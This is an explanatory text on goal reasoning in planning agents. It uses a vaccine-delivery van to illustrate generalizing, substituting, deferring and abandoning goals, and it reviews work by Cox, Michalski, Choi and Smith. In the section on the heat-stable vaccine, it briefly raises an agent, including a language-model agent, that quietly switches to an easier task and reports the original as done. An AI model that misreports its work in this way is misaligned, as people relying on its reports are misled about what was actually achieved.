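In his 2020 paper, Cox adds the *goal trajectory*, a sequence that starts with the initial state and original goal and pairs each later version of the goal with the state in which the agent adopted it. Someone can use the trajectory to compare what the agent achieved with what it set out to do. The agent may also need it. If someone repairs the broken cold box, the van should restore clinic 3's original goal, but the current goal, delivered(3), doesn't show whether the clinic first asked for a cold delivery.

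### Accepted states, timing and the agenda

The counts in the clinic example suggest a simpler way to describe many of these operations, by how they change Acc(g), the set of states in which the goal g holds. A transformation weakens a goal if the new set contains all the old states and at least one more. It strengthens the goal if the new set contains only some of the old states. Replacing a goal with a logically equivalent one leaves the set unchanged. A transformation can also move the goal by removing some accepted states and adding others, as when the planner switches from securing the town centre to securing the current battle site.

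This description does not depend on how the engineer wrote the goal. "Drop clinic 3" and "weaken clinic 3" are different edits to a formula, and they differ in the states they accept. Dropping the clinic allows one more state than weakening it, the one in which clinic 3 gets nothing. A planner looking for the shortest plan would probably choose that state, since it saves a trip.

By this definition, a goal change solves the problem exactly when the new set of goal states includes at least one that the agent can reach. Among the weaker goals that pass this test, the agent could pick the one that accepts the fewest states, which is one way to interpret the advice to change a goal as little as possible. For the van, this means weakening the goal for one of the three clinics, but the agent cannot choose which one by counting states.

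The size of the set does not measure value either. If the boxes contain a vaccine that spoils when warm, delivering it warm is worth no more than delivering nothing. Weakening clinic 3's goal would still leave fewer acceptable states than dropping it, but the van would make a wasted trip.

Accepted states cannot describe every goal operation, because some operations leave the goal's content unchanged. Suppose the van gets its cold boxes back overnight, so it could supply clinics 1 and 2 today and clinic 3 tomorrow. Today's goal would accept the same three states whether the van postponed clinic 3 or dropped it for good. The two cases differ in whether cold(3) is still on the van's agenda and when the van will pursue it.

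Other researchers have concentrated on these aspects. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) defines operations for dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the mental states on which this agent design is based. Each goal has a status, such as suspended, which can change while the condition it specifies stays the same. Cox describes a similar model by Mak Roberts and colleagues, in which a goal's life cycle includes selection, commitment, repair and deferment. β has no such stages; its agenda is just a set of goals with one marked as current.

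The clinic example needs all three kinds of description to keep its options apart:

| What the van does about clinic 3 | States that satisfy today's goal | When it pursues cold(3) | Is cold(3) on its agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the goal to delivered(3) | 2 | Never, but it pursues delivered(3) today | No, delivered(3) has replaced it |
| Defers the goal | 3 | Tomorrow | Yes |
| Abandons the goal | 3 | Never | No |
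| Delegates the goal to another van | 3 | Never, but the other van does | No, it is on the other van's agenda |

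## Generalizing and specializing a goal

The transformation weaken-3 turns cold(3) into delivered(3) because an engineer wrote that replacement into it. Writing replacements by hand would be laborious for an agent with hundreds of predicates. If the engineer instead arranges the predicates in a hierarchy, with "delivered" above "cold", a single transformation can replace any predicate in a goal with its parent. The catalogue's *generalization* works this way, and its *specialization* replaces a parent with one of its children.

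The pairs that change an argument work similarly. *Abstraction* and *concretion* use a hierarchy of object types, while *erosion* and *escalation* use an ordered scale, which may be numerical or a list such as "low, medium, high".

| Operation | Old goal | New goal | States that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Clinic 3 has a cold delivery | Clinic 3 has a delivery | More |
| Specialization | Clinic 3 has a delivery | Clinic 3 has a cold delivery | Fewer |
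| Abstraction | Clinic 3 has a flu vaccine | Clinic 3 has a vaccine | More |
| Concretion | Clinic 3 has a vaccine | Clinic 3 has a flu vaccine | Fewer |
| Erosion | Clinic 3 has at least 100 doses | Clinic 3 has at least 60 doses | More |
| Escalation | Clinic 3 has at least 60 doses | Clinic 3 has at least 100 doses | Fewer |

If the new goal is satisfied by every state that satisfied the old one, and by some others, any plan that achieved the old goal also achieves the new one. If fewer states satisfy the new goal, the agent has to check its plan again. The last column is correct for these six examples, but some hierarchies and scales reverse it.

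### The published conditions

*Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* fully defines only generalization and specialization. Its example is a tower of blocks. The predicate stable-on(x, y) means that block x rests on block y with mortar between them, and its parent predicate, on(x, y), does not require mortar. An agent that runs out of mortar can therefore generalize stable-on(A, B) to on(A, B).

Both definitions start from a goal of the form p(obj₁, obj₂) and return p′(obj₁, obj₂). They differ in where p′ comes from and in what must be true of the agent's resources:

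| Precondition | Generalization | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate and objects | p is in the hierarchy, and both objects have the required type | The same |
| Place in the hierarchy | p′ is the parent of p, and p′ is not ⊤ | p′ is a child of p, and p′ is not a leaf |
| Resources | The agent is short of resources for its current goal | The agent has a surplus of resources for its current goal |

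The symbol ⊤ is a marker above the root of the hierarchy. The root is a usable predicate, so a goal can move up to the root but no further.

The condition about leaves looks like a mistake. A leaf is a predicate with no children, and stable-on has none in the paper. If the agent has generalized its goal from stable-on(A, B) to on(A, B) and more mortar then arrives, it should be able to specialize the goal back to stable-on(A, B), but the condition forbids this because stable-on is a leaf.

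The same thing would happen in any hierarchy, since every branch ends in a leaf. Specialization could never produce the most specific predicates, and in a hierarchy with only two levels it could never apply. The paper's experiments would not have revealed the problem, because they tested generalization but not specialization.

Cox and his co-authors may have wanted the two conditions to mirror each other. But ⊤ lies one step above the highest predicate, while a leaf is a lowest predicate, so the rule stops specialization one level too early. They may instead have meant that the old predicate, p, must not be a leaf. That would be correct but unnecessary, because the definition already requires p to have a child.

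Even with the condition corrected, specialization is not a true inverse of generalization, because each predicate in this hierarchy has one parent but may have several children. If an engineer added centred-on(x, y) as a second child of on(x, y), the agent could generalize either child to on(A, B), and the new goal would not show which one it started from. The definition of specialization requires only that a suitable child exists, and does not determine which to choose. To restore its old goal, the agent would have to look it up in the goal trajectory.

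The definitions also cover only a single atom with two arguments. The van's delivered(3) has one argument, so it would need slightly different definitions. A goal with several atoms also needs a rule for choosing which atom to change.

### When a parent is a weaker goal

An agent generalizes its goal because it lacks something it needs, so replacing the goal with its parent helps only if the parent is easier to achieve. A parent is not necessarily easier just because it is higher in a hierarchy. It is a weaker goal only if Acc(child) ⊂ Acc(parent), which requires the child to *entail* the parent, meaning that every state that satisfies the child also satisfies the parent.

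An engineer can check a change from p(A, B) to p′(A, B) as follows:

1. List the possible states in which p(A, B) is true.
2. Check that p′(A, B) is true in all of them. If it is false in even one, p′(A, B) is not a weaker goal.
3. Look for a state in which p′(A, B) is true and p(A, B) is false. If there is none, the two goals are equivalent and the change gains nothing.
4. Check that the agent can reach at least one of these extra states. Otherwise the new goal is weaker but no more achievable.

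Even the tower example can fail at the second step. If the operator for stacking with mortar adds only stable-on(A, B) to the state, on(A, B) counts as false because it is missing, even though block A is on block B. An agent that had mortared the blocks together and then generalized its goal would have to pull them apart and stack them again without mortar. To prevent this, the operator must add both atoms, or the planner must have a rule that derives on(A, B) from stable-on(A, B).

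Some hierarchies are not based on entailment. A logistics database might list "dispatched" under "delivered" because sending a box off is one stage of delivering it. A box that has left the depot counts as "dispatched" whether it is on the road or at the clinic, but it counts as "delivered" only at the clinic. If the van runs low on fuel and the agent moves up this hierarchy, from "dispatched" to "delivered", it makes its goal harder.

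Even when the hierarchy is sound, replacing a negated predicate with its parent makes the goal stronger, not weaker. Every destroyed bridge is also damaged, so "damaged" is a weaker goal than "destroyed". An army defending the bridge has the goal "not destroyed". Replacing the predicate with its parent gives "not damaged", which is stronger because it also rules out light damage. The formal definition of a goal allows negated atoms, but the published definition of generalization accepts only a plain atom.

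Arguments need the same check. Suppose there are five fighter squadrons, two flying F-15s and three flying F-16s, and each may or may not be at a certain airfield. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible states.

| Goal | States that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Some F-15 squadron is at the airfield | 24 |
| Some fighter squadron is at the airfield | 31 |
| Every F-15 squadron is at the airfield | 8 |
| Every fighter squadron is at the airfield | 1 |

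Replacing "F-15 squadron" with "fighter squadron" makes a goal easier to achieve if any one squadron will do, but much harder if the goal concerns every squadron of the type, because three more squadrons then have to come.

In *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning*, Michalski (1993) draws this distinction for statements about places. If John lives in Fairfax, he also lives in Virginia, because living in a region means occupying some part of it. Good soil in Fairfax does not imply good soil in Virginia, because the claim about Virginia covers every part of the state. As goals, "John lives in Virginia" is easier to achieve than "John lives in Fairfax", but improving the soil throughout Virginia is harder than improving it in Fairfax, so a farmer short of fertilizer should not generalize the soil goal from the county to the state.

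### Lowering a number

Lowering the value in a goal makes the goal easier only if the value is a minimum. A clinic that asks for at least 100 doses is easier to satisfy if it settles for 60. But if the goal is to keep a box at 8 °C or colder, lowering the value to 5 °C makes it harder, and an agent with a failing cool box would need to raise the value. The catalogue defines erosion as a move down the scale, so raising a maximum counts as escalation even though it makes the goal easier. An engineer could avoid this confusion by marking which end of each scale is easier.

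If the atom doses(3, 100) is true only when clinic 3 has exactly 100 doses, replacing 100 with 60 doesn't weaken the goal. No state satisfies both the old goal and the new one, and a van that delivered 80 doses would achieve neither. Erosion weakens the goal only if the planner reads the number as "at least 60".

Scales have an advantage over hierarchies because they let the agent make a smaller change. Generalization replaces a predicate with its parent, and there may be nothing between "cold delivery" and "delivery". With erosion, an agent whose van has room for 85 doses can lower the goal from 100 to 85. Lowering it to 60 would give up 25 doses for no reason. The catalogue's definition gives only the direction of the change, so the agent needs a separate way to decide its size.

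### Transforming knowledge, plans and goals

Cox and his co-authors trace the idea of transforming goals to Michalski's work on machine learning. Michalski described learning as a search in which the learner changes its knowledge step by step until it satisfies a learning goal. He called the types of steps *knowledge transmutations* and arranged most of them in opposite pairs, including generalization and specialization, abstraction and concretion, and insertion and deletion. He noted that these transmutations could apply to goals as well as to facts and general statements.

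The catalogue uses Michalski's terms with different meanings. For Michalski, generalization makes a statement apply to more things, while abstraction gives less detail about the same things. In his example, changing "my pencil is light blue" to "all my pencils are light blue" is generalization, and changing it to "my pencil is blue" is abstraction. By his definitions, changing stable-on(A, B) to on(A, B) is abstraction, because it gives less detail about the same two blocks. The catalogue calls this change generalization because it alters the predicate.

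Applying Michalski's operations to goals under the catalogue's names could therefore have the opposite of the intended effect. The catalogue's generalization is supposed to help an agent that is short of resources, but Michalski's generalization of a universal property strengthens a goal, as when painting one pencil light blue becomes the harder goal of painting all of them.

The risks differ too. A learner that goes from "light blue" to "blue" cannot introduce an error, because the second statement follows from the first. It risks an error when it goes the other way, because it has to guess at a detail. An agent that changes its goal from "light blue" to "blue" makes no false statement either, but it may get a dark blue pencil that nobody wants.

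Planning researchers had also used abstraction before Cox and Veloso, but to make plans easier to find. A planner can leave some details out of a problem, solve the simpler version, and use the solution as an outline for a detailed plan. In 1990, Craig Knoblock worked on how a program could learn suitable abstraction hierarchies. Bergmann and Wilke (1995) write in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* that most hierarchical planners simplify a problem by dropping sentences from its description. They give examples where this works badly, and propose changing the language of the description as well. In the clinic example, dropping sentences might mean ignoring the temperature of the boxes. Changing the language might mean replacing "load the box", "drive to clinic 3" and "unload the box" with one new step, "supply clinic 3".

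A planner that ignores temperature starts by looking for a route that supplies all three clinics. Its temporary goal, "all three clinics delivered", is the same one the van's agent would get by generalizing all three parts of its goal. After finding a route, the planner considers temperature again and tries to assign a cold box to each delivery. It has only two, and the original goal still applies, so it has no solution. An agent that had generalized its goal could drive the same route, deliver three warm boxes, and achieve its new goal.

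### A weaker goal that is worth nothing

Changing the goal from cold(3) to delivered(3) passes all four steps of the entailment test, even when the box holds the vaccine that spoils when warm. Delivering that vaccine warm wastes the trip, and it could be worse than delivering nothing if the clinic sees that its order has arrived and cancels a backup shipment.

The test cannot detect this problem because it compares the two goals only with each other. For Michalski, a good abstraction keeps the information that matters to the learner's goal and discards the rest, so the learner can use its goal to decide which details to drop. When an agent drops details from the goal itself, it needs to use the reason for the goal instead.

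If the agent also knows that the clinic wants to protect its patients, and that only a cold vaccine will do so, it can check whether any of the states that the new goal adds would protect them. None would, so the agent should look for another option, such as waiting for a cold box. If the order were for bandages, a warm delivery would serve the clinic just as well, so the agent could generalize the goal. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases from the hierarchy alone, because "delivered" is above "cold" in both.

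An engineer could try to build the reason into the hierarchy by placing "usable delivery" above "cold delivery" instead. Only cold deliveries of the vaccine would then count as usable, so generalizing the goal would correctly make it no easier to achieve. Warm deliveries would also count for the bandages. This works only if the engineer foresees what makes each product usable. It also assumes that a cold delivery is always usable, which is false for an expired vaccine.

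Michalski's definition of abstraction accepts inferences of this kind, which are usually right but not certain, if their strength is above a chosen threshold. A goal based on such an inference is not strictly weaker than the old one, because a plan that achieves the old goal may not achieve the new one. For example, the van could deliver an expired vaccine cold and still not achieve "usable delivery". This failure is useful because it reveals a flaw in the original goal.

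### Shortages, surpluses and new facts

In the published definitions, a shortage allows generalization and a surplus allows specialization. A shortage is a much better reason to change a goal. A van that is short of cold boxes cannot achieve its current goal, and may accomplish nothing unless it adopts a weaker one. A surplus only means that the van could do more. If clinic 2 has ordered bandages, a spare cold box is no reason to deliver them cold. The agent has a good reason to strengthen a goal when it is restoring one it weakened earlier, or when it knows that the stronger goal would be worth more to somebody.

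Using both kinds of change together can also make a goal unstable. Suppose the van has the transformations weaken-1, weaken-2 and weaken-3. It also has strengthen-1, strengthen-2 and strengthen-3, which turn "delivered" back into "cold" whenever the van has more cold boxes than its goal requires. With two cold boxes and a goal of three cold deliveries, the agent weakens all three parts of the goal, as before. The new goal requires no cold boxes, so both are now spare. The next time the agent runs β, it strengthens all three parts, which restores the original goal. The goal will switch back and forth each time the agent reconsiders it, even though nothing in the world has changed.

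Cox and Zhang had their users look for a balance between goals and resources, which here would mean two cold deliveries and one warm one. The agent could reach this balance by changing one part of the goal at a time, strengthening a part only if it has enough boxes for the resulting goal. Starting from three warm deliveries, it would strengthen two and then stop.

New facts can justify either kind of change even when resources stay the same. If the manufacturer reports that the vaccine keeps for a day at room temperature, the agent can safely generalize "cold delivery" to "delivery" for a clinic an hour away. It might do so even with enough cold boxes, to save one for a later trip. If the agent instead learns that a box labelled as bandages contains a vaccine that has to stay cold, it should specialize its goal from "delivery" to "cold delivery", whether or not it has a cold box to spare.

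The published definitions would prevent both changes, since generalization requires a shortage and specialization requires a surplus. To make the agent respond to this kind of news, an engineer would have to add transformations whose preconditions concern the box's contents and how long they keep.

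## Substituting one goal for another

Suppose the depot also stocks a heat-stable flu vaccine, which needs no cold box. The van could take it to clinic 3 instead of the ordinary flu vaccine the clinic ordered. The new goal is neither weaker nor stronger than the old one, because a plan that achieves one need not achieve the other. Most people would call this a substitution, but in the 1998 catalogue the term covers only replacing a goal with an equivalent one, satisfied by the same states.

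### The same goal in different words

Two goals can be equivalent by logic alone. For example, De Morgan's laws, which are rules for moving "not" inside a statement, turn "it is not true that bridge 1 or bridge 2 is open" into "bridge 1 is not open and bridge 2 is not open". Other goals are semantically equivalent, meaning that they are equivalent only because of facts about the domain. "Bridge 1 is not open" means the same as "bridge 1 is closed" only if every bridge is always either open or closed.

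Replacing a goal with an equivalent one does not help an agent that is short of resources, because the same plans achieve both. An agent that needs a third cold box to make three cold deliveries will still need it however the goal is worded. But a new wording can help the planner find a plan that already exists.

A planner that works backward needs a goal whose atoms match the effects of its actions. If closing a bridge has the effect closed(b), the planner can work from closed(b₁) ∧ closed(b₂), but not from "no bridge is open", which doesn't match that effect. Veloso and colleagues describe planners that convert conditions about "all" objects of some type, such as the packages in Pittsburgh, into a list of atoms. The list is equivalent to the original condition only until another such object appears.

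Even when both wordings consist of plain atoms, one may be easier to search from. In the two-block world, ontable(A) ∧ ontable(B) and clear(A) ∧ clear(B) hold in the same single state, the one with both blocks on the table. If block A starts on top of block B, each goal has one atom missing:

| Goal | Missing atom | Actions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| ontable(A) ∧ ontable(B) | ontable(A) | putdown(A) |
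| clear(A) ∧ clear(B) | clear(B) | unstack(A, B), putdown(B), stack(B, A) |

With the first wording, the planner has only one action to consider, and unstack(A, B) achieves its precondition, holding(A). With the second wording, the planner has three, and two of them require the hand to be holding B, which is underneath A. The useful action, unstack(A, B), makes clear(A) false, and the planner might try to restore clear(A) by putting A back on B. Both searches can end with the same plan, ⟨unstack(A, B), putdown(A)⟩, but the second can go wrong in more ways. A planner that searches forward without guidance from the goal would gain nothing from the change, because it would examine the same states either way.

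This equivalence also fails if someone adds a third block, C, because A can then be clear while sitting on C, or be on the table with C on top of it. Neither goal implies the other in that case, so an agent that still swapped them would change which states satisfy its goal.

A goal's wording can also affect how an agent can change it later. The published definition of generalization accepts only a plain atom, so an agent cannot generalize "bridge 1 is not open". The agent could first substitute "bridge 1 is closed" and then generalize that to "bridge 1 is restricted", if the hierarchy contains such a predicate.

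### A similar goal that the agent can achieve

In everyday usage, substitution means replacing a goal with a similar one that the agent can achieve, such as sending the heat-stable vaccine. If clinic 3 can receive only one delivery, no state satisfies both the old goal and the new one.

A broader goal, "clinic 3 has a flu vaccine that works", covers both the ordinary vaccine and the heat-stable one. The agent could therefore switch vaccines by moving up to this goal and then down a different branch, but it may do better to keep the broader goal. The planner could then send the heat-stable vaccine today, but still send the ordinary one if another cold box turned up before the van left.

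Kondrakunta and colleagues define goal change as a move to a different goal that is as similar as possible to the original. To apply this definition, an agent needs a way to measure how much two goals differ. It could count the parts of the goal that have changed, or the levels it must go up in a hierarchy to find a shared parent. It could also check whether both goals serve the same higher objective.

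These measures can give different results. Suppose the original goal is arrives(flu-A, clinic 3, cold), where flu-A is the ordinary vaccine and flu-B is the heat-stable one. The depot's product hierarchy groups vaccines by disease. The depot also has a heat-stable typhoid vaccine, and a bus could take clinic 3's patients to clinic 2.

| Replacement goal | Parts changed | Steps up to a shared parent | Would it protect clinic 3's patients from flu? |
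|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-A arrives at clinic 3 warm | 1 | 0 (same product) | No, it spoils |
| Flu-B arrives at clinic 3 warm | 2 | 1 (flu vaccines) | Yes |
| Typhoid vaccine arrives at clinic 3 warm | 2 | 2 (vaccines) | No |
| Clinic 3's patients are at clinic 2 | All | No shared parent | Yes, if clinic 2 has enough flu-A |

Counting changed parts favours the spoiled vaccine, and so does the product hierarchy, because the product is the same. Judging by the higher objective rules out the spoiled vaccine and the typhoid vaccine and leaves flu-B and the bus, although the other two measures rank the bus last. The hierarchy's ranking depends on how the depot sorts its stock. If the depot grouped vaccines by storage temperature instead of disease, flu-B would be two steps from the parent it shares with flu-A, no closer than the typhoid vaccine.

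The town-centre example has the same problem. Replacing the goal location with an adjacent one changes one argument and moves the goal a short distance on the map, but the new goal is a good replacement only because the battle has moved there. If the battle had moved 50 kilometres away, the adjacent location would have been useless.

Measures based on wording have the advantage that an agent can calculate them without knowing what the goal is for. It could use them to list candidates and check each one against the objective. But a list of the closest wordings would probably not include the bus. To find that option, the agent would have to start from the objective and plan.

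### Replacing a means or an end

As with John's newspaper, whether sending flu-B changes the agent's goal depends on what the agent has recorded. If its only goal for clinic 3 is arrives(flu-A, clinic 3, cold), sending flu-B replaces an end. If it also has the goal protected(3), meaning that clinic 3's patients are protected from flu, and has recorded the delivery as a step toward it, sending flu-B is a new means to the same end, even though the van makes the same trip with the same box as in the first case.

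*Goal Regression* (1998), a paper on the theory of plan construction, roughly divides practical reasoning into adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans and executing them. If the agent has recorded protected(3), choosing flu-B is part of constructing a plan, and the agent can test the choice by checking whether the plan achieves protected(3). Otherwise, choosing flu-B means adopting a new goal, and the agent needs some other basis for the choice, such as similarity or a person's approval.

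Ordinary planners can already replace one means of achieving a goal with another. Veloso and colleagues use the term "jump" for a switch to an alternative that the planner had earlier passed over. A planner can jump when a *usability condition* fails. This is a requirement that the planner cannot bring about, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter. If the van cannot obtain more cold boxes, having one available is a usability condition for supplying flu-A. When the last spare box breaks, the planner has to look for another action that achieves protected(3), such as supplying flu-B.

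Good news can also prompt a jump, as when flu-B comes back into stock. In both cases protected(3) remains the goal throughout.

The higher goal may itself be a means to something else, but in practice an agent treats the highest goals that someone has recorded as its ends. For example, the clinic might want its patients protected so that the local school can stay open. An agent with no record of this reason will treat protected(3) as an end and will not consider other ways of keeping the school open.

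*Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises*, the source of the icy-turn demonstration, appears in the collection edited by Aha and colleagues and uses "goal substitution" in yet another sense. Avoiding a crash is neither equivalent nor especially similar to following the route. The agent has both goals from the start and only changes their priorities temporarily, which Kondrakunta and colleagues also count as a form of goal change.

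In the same episode, the agent also replaces a means to its goal. After missing its turn, it can compute a new route because it has the higher goal of reaching its destination. If its only goal had been to follow the original route, it would still have avoided the crash, but it would then have had no basis for choosing another road.

### What the agent has to record

The stored reasons for the decisions in a plan are its *plan rationale*. Polyak and Tate reviewed the use of rationale in planning under three headings, causality, dependencies and decisions, and argued for recording it explicitly. The delivery to clinic 3 shows why an agent might need all three:

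- The causal record would link the delivery to its purpose. Flu-A reaches the clinic, a nurse gives it to the patients, and protected(3) becomes true.
- The dependencies would include the facts on which the plan rests, such as flu-A spoiling when warm.
- The record of decisions would explain why the dispatcher chose flu-A over flu-B.

Without the causal link, the agent cannot tell that flu-B would serve the same purpose. Without the dependencies, it might not see that news of a longer shelf life makes the substitution unnecessary. The agent also needs the record of decisions, because the dispatcher may have had a good reason to reject flu-B. If flu-B is unsuitable for infants and clinic 3 treats infants, the agent should not send it. If the dispatcher rejected it because it costs more, the shortage of cold boxes may now justify the expense.

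A planner can record many of these reasons automatically because it chose the steps itself. It did not choose its top-level goal, so someone else has to supply the reason for that goal. When Prodigy/Analogy works alone, its annotated plans lack that reason. *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso et al., 1997) adds it by having users link their objectives. In the clinic example, a dispatcher could use such a link to connect the delivery to protected(3).

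Besides the link, the agent needs a description of an action that uses flu-B to achieve protected(3). If its operators include only flu-A, it will have the clinic's reason for wanting the delivery but no other way to meet that need.

One goal or step may also serve several purposes. Veloso and colleagues point out that before a planner cuts a step that seems unnecessary, it has to check that the step has no other role in the plan. An agent needs to make the same check before a substitution. Suppose flu-B suits the patients at clinic 2 but not those at clinic 3. The agent could send flu-B to clinic 2 and use the cold box this frees for clinic 3, which would protect all the patients. But if clinic 2 had planned to send blood samples back in that box, the samples would spoil. The agent can foresee this only if it has recorded both uses of the box.

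### Whether the heat-stable vaccine counts as success

If the van delivers flu-B to clinic 3, the agent achieves its current goal but not its original one. To tell whether the delivery met the clinic's need, it has to know why the clinic placed the order.

| Why clinic 3 ordered flu-A | Does flu-B serve the same purpose? |
|---|---|
| To protect its patients this winter | Yes, if it covers the same strains and suits the patients |
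| To give second doses to patients who started with flu-A | Only if patients can safely and effectively mix the two |
| To test flu-A in a clinical trial | No |

Even in the first case, the agent needs to know more than the name of the higher goal. There have to be enough doses of flu-B, they have to arrive in time, and the clinic's staff have to be able and willing to use them. A partial shipment might protect some patients, but the classical goal protected(3) would still be false.

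The goal trajectory would show that the agent had replaced flu-A with flu-B, but not whether the replacement was acceptable. If the agent reported only that it had supplied all three clinics, it would hide the change, as would a language-model agent that completed an easier task and reported the original one as done. The agent should report that it sent flu-B to clinic 3 because it had only two cold boxes. The clinic could then refuse the vaccine before anyone used it. If the agent does not know why the clinic ordered flu-A, it would do better to ask before the van leaves the depot, while it can still give clinic 3 one of the cold boxes and send flu-B somewhere else.

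## Deferring, retracting and abandoning a goal

If the depot has no substitute vaccine, the van with two cold boxes has to skip clinic 3 today. Whether the clinic ever gets its delivery then depends on what the agent does with the goal cold(3).

The agent could defer the goal, abandon it, or retract it, which leaves open whether it will return to the goal. Two questions separate the three:

| Operation | Is the goal still on the agenda? | What would bring it back? |
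|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Yes | A date, an event or a rise in its priority |
| Retraction | Possibly | The end of the obstacle, if the agent kept a record of the goal |
| Abandonment | No | Only a fresh decision to adopt it |

A goal deferred without a date is a hard case. Suppose the agent marks cold(3) as "later" and sets no day or condition for returning to it. The goal is still on the agenda, so this counts as deferral, but if new orders arrive every morning, the van may never supply clinic 3. This could be worse than abandoning the goal, because a clinic that sees its order listed as pending may not look for another supplier. To be useful, a deferral needs to keep the goal on the agenda and set a day or condition for returning to it.

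The other hard case is a retracted goal whose obstacle disappears. Suppose a mechanic repairs a third cold box an hour after the agent retracts cold(3). Because β has replaced the van's goal on the agenda with a shorter one, the agent won't return to the old goal unless it looks it up in its goal trajectory or forms it again. Otherwise, retraction in β amounts to abandonment, even if the engineer meant it to be temporary.

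### Priorities that follow the situation

An agent can also defer a goal by ranking other goals above it. ICARUS, a cognitive architecture (a general design for an agent's memory and reasoning), does this automatically. Choi, in *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture*, gives it a long-term memory of general goals. A programmer assigns each goal a default priority and, usually, a condition under which it is relevant. The agent then repeats a short cycle:

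1. It works out from its sensors what is true at the moment.
2. It finds the general goals whose conditions hold and adds a specific version of each to its current goals.
3. It multiplies each goal's default priority by the degree to which the condition holds, from 0 to 1.
4. It acts on the goal with the highest result, and then on lower ones if it can do so at the same time.

In one of Choi's examples, an ICARUS agent is driving a simulated car to a destination when a pedestrian steps into the road. This meets the condition of a general rule in the agent's long-term memory, so the agent adds the goal of stopping. Once the pedestrian has gone, the condition no longer holds and the next cycle does not produce the goal, so ICARUS needs no separate operation to retract it. The rule stays in long-term memory, and another pedestrian would trigger it again.

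Choi's ambulance example shows how a goal's priority can change. Obeying traffic signals has a default priority of 2 and applies when there is no emergency, while cruising along the road has a priority of 1. While the ambulance waits at a red light, the emergency level rises to 8 out of 10. The condition "no emergency" now holds only to degree 0.2, so the priority of obeying the signal falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, below that of cruising, and the ambulance drives through the red light. By the next junction the emergency level has dropped to 3, so the priority of obeying signals is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the ambulance obeys them again.

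The switch happens at level 5, where the two priorities are equal, only because the programmer chose defaults of 2 and 1. With a default of 6 for obeying signals, the priority at level 8 would be 1.2, and the ambulance would have kept waiting.

Choi compared the new design with the older ICARUS, whose top-level goals never changed, by describing how each would handle two driving scenarios. He argued that quantitative measures would not represent the benefit well. The scenarios show that changing priorities makes this behaviour easier to program, but they do not measure how many more goals an agent would achieve. Kondrakunta and colleagues count priority shifts as goal changes, citing a later article by Choi, *Reactive goal management in a cognitive architecture* (2011).

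### Deferred goals that expire

The ambulance regains its general goal of obeying signals, but it can no longer stop at the light it passed. An agent can therefore lose a particular goal permanently even when its priorities change only temporarily.

Classical goals cannot represent the value lost by achieving a goal late, because they concern only the state at the end of the plan. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, extend goals to include deadlines and conditions that must hold throughout a period. They also allow soft deadlines. For example, an agent that should achieve a goal by noon may achieve it slightly late, at some loss of value.

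Suppose it is 11:00 and the van has two deliveries to make, each taking an hour. A box of bandages is worth 10 points at any time today, and a vaccine is worth 6 points but only if it arrives by noon. An agent that ranks goals by value delivers the bandages first and scores only 10, because the vaccine goal expires at noon. Delivering the vaccine first scores 16. The agent should therefore compare how many points it would lose by deferring each goal, which is 0 for the bandages and 6 for the vaccine. If the vaccine were still worth 4 points at 13:00, deferring it would lose only 2.

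The agent should also remove an expired goal from its agenda. Otherwise the van may make a special trip tomorrow with a vaccine that nobody can use. So a deferred goal needs two triggers, one for resuming it and one for abandoning it.

### Choosing which goals to keep

When an agent has more goals than it can achieve, it has to decide which ones to leave out. NASA often has this problem. Space telescopes receive many more requests for observations than they can carry out, and a Mars rover can reach only a few of the rocks that geologists would like it to visit. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, points out that most planners try to achieve every goal and fail if they cannot. *Oversubscription planning* instead looks for the most valuable set of goals that the agent can achieve with the resources it has.

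*Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) defines such a problem as ⟨V, A, I, c, u, b⟩. V is the set of variables that describe the world, A is the set of actions, and I is the initial state. The function c gives each action a cost, u gives each fact a utility, and b is the budget. A plan π is acceptable if the agent can execute it and its total cost c(π) is at most b. The plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of the facts that are true at the end, and the best plan is the acceptable one with the highest utility.

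The definition has only *soft goals*, which are facts with a utility above zero. The planner can leave out any of them, which lowers the plan's score but does not make the plan a failure.

For example, suppose an underwater vehicle has 7 units of battery and could survey three sites, worth 10, 7 and 6 points. Surveying them would use 6, 4 and 3 units, respectively.

| Sites surveyed | Cost | Value |
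|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Site 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Site 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Site 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sites 2 and 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Sites 1 and 3 | 9 | Over budget |
| Sites 1 and 2 | 10 | Over budget |
| All three | 13 | Over budget |

Surveying the most valuable site first uses 6 units of battery and scores 10, but leaves too little for either of the others. The best choice is to drop site 1 and survey the other two, which scores 13. Ranking the sites by value per unit of battery finds this answer, but that rule can fail too. With only 6 units, it would pick site 3 first and leave too little battery for another site, scoring 6 when site 1 alone would score 10. Checking every combination always works, but the number of combinations doubles with each added site, and 100 sites have about 10³⁰.

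The table also assumes that each site has a fixed cost. In Smith's rover example, driving from the start to rock 1 or rock 2 uses 4 units, driving from rock 1 to rock 2 uses 2, and photographing either rock uses 1. A rover with 8 units can photograph both rocks (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8), but counting each photograph separately at 5 units gives a total of 10, which would wrongly rule out the second one.

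Smith's method handles this by treating the choice of goals as an *orienteering problem*, in which a traveller with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect as many prizes as possible. The program first estimates the resources each experiment needs, excluding driving. It then builds a map that includes the resources needed for driving, searches for a good route, and passes the experiments to the planner in route order. The route is only advice, because the map leaves out some interactions between experiments. For instance, the rover has to extend its arm both to take a sample and to take a close-up, so doing them together can save effort.

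Smith tested a partial version on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks, with up to three experiments on each rock. On average, its plans were 10% to 30% better than those from greedy methods, which take whatever looks best at each step. The advantage was larger when the worthwhile rocks were far apart and disappeared when the rover had plenty of resources. Smith describes these results as preliminary.

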